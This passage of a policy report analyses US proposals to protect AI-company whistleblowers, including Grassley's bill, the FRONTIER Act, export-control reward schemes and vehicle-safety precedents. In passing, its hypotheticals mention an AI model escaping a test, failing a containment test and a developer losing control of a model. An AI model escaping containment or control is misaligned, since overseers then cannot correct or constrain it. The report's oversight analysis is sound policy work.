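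In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a measure without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500. Its account of the attempt does not name an objector or explain why the bill did not pass, and no objector was publicly known by early December.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did explain why he blocked another AI bill on September 16. The bill, from fellow Republican John Kennedy, would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Paul said that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build such a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). We can infer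 little from this about the opposition to Grassley's bill, which would not require anyone to change an AI system.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. The defence bill is the only realistic chance to pass a law protecting AI employees before that date. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the bill's contents at the end of November, with much of the attention on chip exports to China.

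If the amendment fails, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. That may help, because there will be new committee chairs and many Democrats want to regulate AI. But the party will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate and far short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Any successful bill will probably still need Republican sponsors.

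### What the other federal proposals offer staff

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It includes whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues consider a step forward but weaker than Grassley's. For three years, it would also override state laws on how companies develop AI models.

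Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into separate bills so that several committees could work on it at once. Saxena reports that bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The safety rules moved into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. Companies that train the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. The bill would also create a senior Commerce Department post for AI security. The commerce secretary could restrict a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Neither WLRN nor Saxena lists a whistleblower section among the bill's main provisions.

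The FRONTIER Act would still matter to whistleblowers because it would create federal duties that a company could break. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects reports of federal violations, so an employee there would be protected for reporting a missed duty even if the act did not mention whistleblowers. But the act's original version could also have weakened employees' protection. Trahan's office said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If that displaced SB 53's whistleblower chapter without replacing it, covered employees would lose protection for reporting lawful but catastrophic dangers. Trahan's revised version would override only state laws that are less strict, according to Lau and colleagues' November roundup, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

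Two other proposals would give the government more power over developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in Transformer, reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from a bipartisan group in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

Both ideas could help whistleblowers, though that isn't their main purpose. If releasing a model required approval, an employee who knew that the company had hidden a failed test from the government would probably have a violation to report. If federal evaluators worked inside the company, staff could take concerns to someone in government who already understood the system. Trade secret immunity could cover a confidential report of a suspected violation to these evaluators because, unlike METR's staff,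 they would be government officials. Employees would still need a law against retaliation to talk to them safely about dangers that aren't suspected violations.

A narrower proposal, in a House subcommittee's draft for the 2027 defence bill, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents in the Defense Department. The draft includes protected disclosures but leaves other details vague, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The programme would not provide general protection for employees of AI companies.

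The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, set up oversight teams, hire external auditors and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings. None of these commitments gives an employee a legal right against retaliation.

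Telling an auditor could help, if the company allows staff to speak freely. But the accord is not a law, so an employee who reports that the company has ignored it is not reporting a legal violation. Existing law might protect the employee if the company had also lied to investors about its compliance.

### What supporters would change

Supporters of Grassley's bill want Congress to pass it, preferably with amendments. Gitau and colleagues would remove the words about failing to respond and protect people who help a whistleblower or refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. They would also extend the bill to cover reports of violations of state AI laws. As written, it does not protect an employee who reports only that a company has broken SB 53, even though California and New York impose more detailed safety duties than the federal government does.

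They would extend the bill to outside evaluators. The bill bans retaliation only by employers. If a METR researcher found that a developer had misrepresented test results, the developer could end the researcher's access to its models without breaking the proposed law, because the researcher works for METR. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues are also concerned about unpaid academics and independent testers, some of whom have no such agreement.

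The bill is also weak on restrictive contracts. Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI began when he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, before he had made any report that the bill would protect, so a ban on retaliation for reporting might not have helped him. Both papers therefore propose an equivalent of Rule 21F-17, which would make it illegal even to impose a restrictive agreement. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that broad NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

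Equity presents a similar problem because the bill does not mention it. If an engineer earning $400,000 a year spent a year out of work, double back pay would come to $800,000, which would not make up for losing $2 million in vested equity. A court might include the equity in compensatory damages, but it could also decide that shares in a private company are too hard to value. Supporters want the bill to cover equity expressly.

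Gitau and colleagues would also make these changes:

- Courts would presume retaliation if the employer acted within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proved otherwise.
- Employers could not retaliate through an employee's immigration status.
- Organizations that retaliated could face penalties of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.
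- Employees could go public if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

The penalty would matter to a large company, unlike California's $10,000 maximum, but it would also make the bill harder to pass. The presumption and the protection for immigration status would put very little burden on companies that do not retaliate.

Protecting employees who go public is the most contentious of these ideas, though federal employees already have a version of this protection. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions despite a hijacking threat. A similar right for AI employees would need limits on the technical detail they could disclose, because publishing a method for making a model dangerous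 could cause the harm the employee wants to prevent.

The bill already includes part of the proposal for temporary relief. Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to grant this relief as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. The aviation procedure lets the Labor Department order reinstatement at that stage, before the case is over, although courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders under Sarbanes-Oxley.

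### The case against a federal law

Most public objections concern AI legislation in general. Trump said in September 2026 that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Liccardo reports that opponents of safety rules often cite competition with China.

These arguments are weaker against a whistleblower bill than against limits on building models. Existing powers give little protection to an employee in San Francisco who reports a serious but lawful danger that is below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The bill would not slow a company's research or require approval for a release. It could also help the United States compete with China by protecting employees who report that a model is vulnerable to theft.

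The bill's breadth is a better reason for concern. It would cover almost every employer that uses AI, including small businesses with no safety staff, and many ordinary disputes about software could become retaliation claims. The "substantial and specific" test would defeat the weakest claims, but employers would still have to pay lawyers to fight them. Congress could limit the danger provision to companies that develop advanced models, but the hospital nurse would lose protection for a warning that might save lives.

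Companies could also object that an employee may send sensitive information to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they protect secrets. Sarbanes-Oxley already allows reports to any member, but a leaked account of a company's finances is less useful to a foreign government than the design of an advanced model. Congress could meet this objection by setting up a secure channel for technical evidence while still protecting employees who tell any member that a danger exists.

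## Could financial rewards work for AI?

Grassley's bill would protect AI company employees from retaliation but would not pay them for their information. Congress could add awards by copying the SEC's programme, which gives whistleblowers a share of the penalties the SEC collects, but few people would ever receive one. If an employee correctly reported a danger that broke no law, there would be no fine from which to pay her, even if the government acted on her report.

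### What a share of an AI fine would be worth

Even where a safety law exists, the fines are small. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, which is the maximum fine per violation under SB 53. Under the SEC's formula, an employee whose report led to one maximum fine would therefore receive nothing.

If California had no such threshold and paid the full 30%, she would get $300,000. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) use self-reported figures to estimate that Anthropic's engineers earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. The award would replace about six and a half months of that pay.

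The table applies the SEC's percentages to penalties in AI laws and proposals. None of them actually provides for awards.

| Penalty | Amount collected | Award at 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One maximum fine under SB 53 | $1 million | Nothing, or $100,000 to $300,000 without the threshold |
| One maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $300,000 to $900,000 |
| 60 days at the top daily rate in the draft Great American AI Act | $60 million | $6 million to $18 million |

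Suppose the San Francisco engineer in the earlier example would lose $1 million in unvested equity if her company fired her. A 30% award would cover that loss only if the government collected at least $3.3 million, and a 10% award only if it collected $10 million. If she thought she had a one-in-four chance of an award, the government would have to collect four times as much for the expected award to cover her loss.

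Beri and Baker, who propose a dedicated whistleblower office for AI, suggest paying whistleblowers more than 10% to 30% of the penalty, unless penalties are large enough for that share to make up for the careers they risk. They draw on an economic model in which the best reward rises with what the wrongdoer gains from breaking the law and what the whistleblower stands to lose, both of which are high in AI. They would still keep the reward below the penalty, because otherwise an employee and an employer could plan a violation together, pay the fine and split the profit.

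Giving whistleblowers a higher percentage can't make up for small fines, since even 90% of SB 53's maximum is only $900,000. Legislators would have to raise the fines first.

### Awards for exposing lies to investors and the government

An AI company employee can already earn an SEC award by showing that a developer misled investors. If the SEC collected $50 million from a developer that had lied to investors about losing control of a model, the employee who reported the lie could receive $5 million to $15 million. That would outweigh what most engineers would lose by reporting.

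Some of the SEC's AI cases have been far too small to lead to a whistleblower award. Legal 500 cites the SEC's settlements with two investment advisers over "AI washing", which means exaggerating a company's use of AI. The two firms paid a total of $400,000.

The SEC also focuses on harm to investors rather than to the public. A hidden flaw in a model can endanger many people without much effect on the share price. SEC awards give employees less reason to report such a flaw than to report a false claim about revenue, which can cost shareholders billions even if it endangers nobody.

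The False Claims Act could reward an employee whose company lied to a federal agency to get paid. Suppose an agency paid $10 million for a model after the developer certified that the model had passed a containment test it had failed. If a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the company could owe $30 million, and the employee would normally receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the government took over her case.

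She would have to show that the company knew the certificate was false and that the falsehood mattered to the agency's decision to pay. If the contract didn't cover containment, she would probably have no case. Even without a new whistleblower law, federal agencies could make more reports eligible for rewards by writing specific safety tests into their AI contracts.

### The precedent in vehicle safety

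The closest precedent for paying for safety information comes from the car industry. In 2015 Congress allowed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told NHTSA in 2016 that the company was mishandling engine defects. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million over late recalls of 1.6 million vehicles and inaccurate reports to the agency. Much of that sum was deferred or earmarked for safety improvements, and the companies paid $81 million in cash. In November 2021, NHTSA made the programme's first award, giving Kim the maximum 30% of the cash, or more than $24 million.

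A carmaker that learns of a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and recall the vehicles, so hiding the defect is itself a violation. Kim therefore did not need to identify a broken rule about how to build an engine. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is more than $100 million.

SB 53 has no equivalent duty. It generally requires a company to report a loss of control only if someone has died or been injured. If developers had to report dangerous flaws they found in testing, and faced penalties as large as those carmakers face, a safety award could work for AI without a separate rule for every way a model can go wrong.

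Speed would still be a problem. Kim waited five years for his money, and an AI developer can release several generations of models in that time. Hyundai also fired him during the wait, accusing him of leaking trade secrets, though it later had to reinstate him. A single large award is also too little evidence to tell whether the programme has made carmakers report defects sooner.

### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

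Congress has come closer to paying for information about AI chips than about AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Under the proposed Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, BIS would reward people who report violations.

A House committee approved its version of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), and the Senate passed the bill unanimously in May (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). In June the bill was waiting for action in the House (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that the House had passed it.

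It could lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3. In November, lawmakers were pressing to keep three other chip bills in the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Under the Senate's text (congress.wiki, 2026), an award would be 10% to 30% of the fine collected. This version omits the original bill's $1 million threshold. People who are not US citizens could receive awards, which matters because most export violations happen abroad. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation.

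Awards for reporting illegal chip exports could be large because export fines are large. Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. The 2025 total included $95 million from Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design tools to restricted organizations in China. Under the Senate's text, a whistleblower in that case could have received $9.5 million to $28.5 million.

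Most years bring in much less. IAPS's *Issue Brief*, from a think tank that supports the bill, puts the median since 2011 at $29 million a year, which would allow at most $8.7 million in total awards. Many smugglers are also small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, where BIS may struggle to collect anything. Someone who exposed one of them could give the government valuable information and receive no money.

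People who report chip smuggling can already seek an award from the Treasury, but only if the case involves money laundering or sanctions. IAPS explains that a penalty from BIS alone does not count. The National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* also mentions a Justice Department pilot programme that accepts reports of export violations.

The chip bill's ban on retaliation has the same problem that defeated Paul Somers's claim in *Digital Realty*. The bill protects a "whistleblower" who reports to an employer, but defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the commerce secretary. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, an employee who told only a manager would have no protection.

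The Senate approved awards for reports of chip smuggling, but four months later it failed to pass Grassley's bill by unanimous consent, even though that bill would pay no awards. One likely reason is that the chip bill targets smugglers breaking existing law, while Grassley's bill would give new rights to staff at nearly every company that uses AI. The chip bill would not help the San Francisco engineer, because a model's escape from a test doesn't violate export rules unless controlled technology also leaves the country.

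### Payments that don't depend on a fine

A programme could instead compensate whistleblowers for the money they lose. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, suggests paying them half of it. Someone who gave up $2 million in equity would receive $1 million, whether or not the company had broken a law. Whoever ran the programme would have to value shares in private companies and decide which warnings deserved compensation.

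Ganz and Koch would require courts to include lost equity in the compensation that employers pay for retaliation. Their guide also recommends fines for retaliation that rise with the company's revenue and ideally go to the person harmed, but it does not recommend rewards for information.

If Congress set those fines at up to 1% of revenue, as Gitau and colleagues propose, an employee of a company with $5 billion in revenue could receive about twice Kim's award. But the money would go only to employees who faced retaliation, however minor their warnings were. An employee who gave the government vital information anonymously and kept her job would get nothing.

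A fixed payment would be more predictable. An agency might pay $500,000 for a report that led a developer to repair a serious flaw, and $3 million if the flaw could have caused a catastrophe. An annual charge on developers could fund these payments. If five companies each paid $10 million, the money would cover 16 of the larger payments a year.

This design suits warnings that prevent harm, because it does not require a violation. But officials would have no court ruling to guide them in judging how dangerous an unreleased model was, and developers would have reason to dispute awards from a fund they paid for. Neither Grassley's bill nor Ganz and Koch's guide includes fixed payments or a charge on developers.

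AIWI lists private organizations that already offer AI whistleblowers free lawyers and grants, including the LASST AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund. These organizations choose which cases to support, and their grants help whistleblowers with the costs of speaking up but don't reward them for it.

Many AI engineers in the United States are foreign citizens, and an award does little to help them if it arrives after they have had to leave the country. Ganz and Koch propose letting dismissed whistleblowers stay temporarily. Beri and Baker suggest using S visas, which the government can give to foreign informants.

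### Could rewards draw out secrets?

A possible reward of millions of dollars gives employees a reason to copy as much evidence as they can, and an agency that stores technical files from several AI companies would be an obvious target for foreign spies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists trade secrets and the misuse of information to compromise security among the concerns that whistleblower rules have to manage.

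Rewards could also reduce leaks. If an AI programme paid only people who brought their information to the agency, as the SEC's does, whistleblowers would have a reason not to go to a journalist first. The programme could also pay for a written account of the danger, so that the agency could request only the technical files it needed.

The chip bill has a weak rule against rewarding people for information they obtained by committing a crime. It denies them an award unless they reported the information to a supervisor or a senior compliance officer at least 120 days earlier. Someone who broke into a company's files could therefore still qualify by telling a supervisor and waiting four months. IAPS supports the bill but suggests that its exceptions for such information may be too broad.

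A foreign rival could also send plausible false reports to tie up an American developer in investigations. The chip bill requires people who want an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury, but that does little to deter someone American prosecutors cannot reach.

### Would weak reports overwhelm the agency?

Critics whom Beri and Baker cite say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips, which would mean at least 540 tips per person in fiscal year 2025. An AI office would probably have fewer staff, and it could receive tips from anyone who had a strange conversation with a chatbot. Checking a serious report might require an expert to repeat the company's tests.

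Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed, because companies have little reason to obey the law if they expect a fine anyway. They are right about the companies' incentives, but false reports also take up staff time. The engineer's warning about a model due for release in three weeks could sit unread behind thousands of others.

NHTSA limits this problem by paying only employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers. An AI programme could similarly restrict awards to people with access to non-public models or internal records. That would include METR's researchers and exclude most chatbot users, but it would also exclude an independent researcher who found a dangerous flaw in a public model.

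### Should safety staff qualify?

The chip bill generally denies rewards to compliance staff and internal auditors, whose job is already to find violations. A similar rule for AI companies could exclude safety testers, who may be the only people who know about a dangerous flaw.

The bill lets excluded staff qualify 120 days after they report a problem internally, which would be far too late for the engineer. They can also qualify if they reasonably believe their report is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm", but that exception does not mention death or injury. Congress would have to change both provisions before using the bill as a model for AI.

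Paying testers carries a different risk, because a tester might earn more by reporting a flaw to the government than by getting it fixed. NHTSA's programme generally requires employees to use their company's internal reporting system first if it protects them from retaliation, unless they reasonably expect retaliation anyway. An AI programme could adopt that rule with a waiting period of days rather than months, and waive the wait when a release is imminent.

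Beri and Baker also warn that very generous rewards could make AI companies resist other forms of oversight, such as outside audits. They suggest it may be better to start with a few laws and add others gradually.
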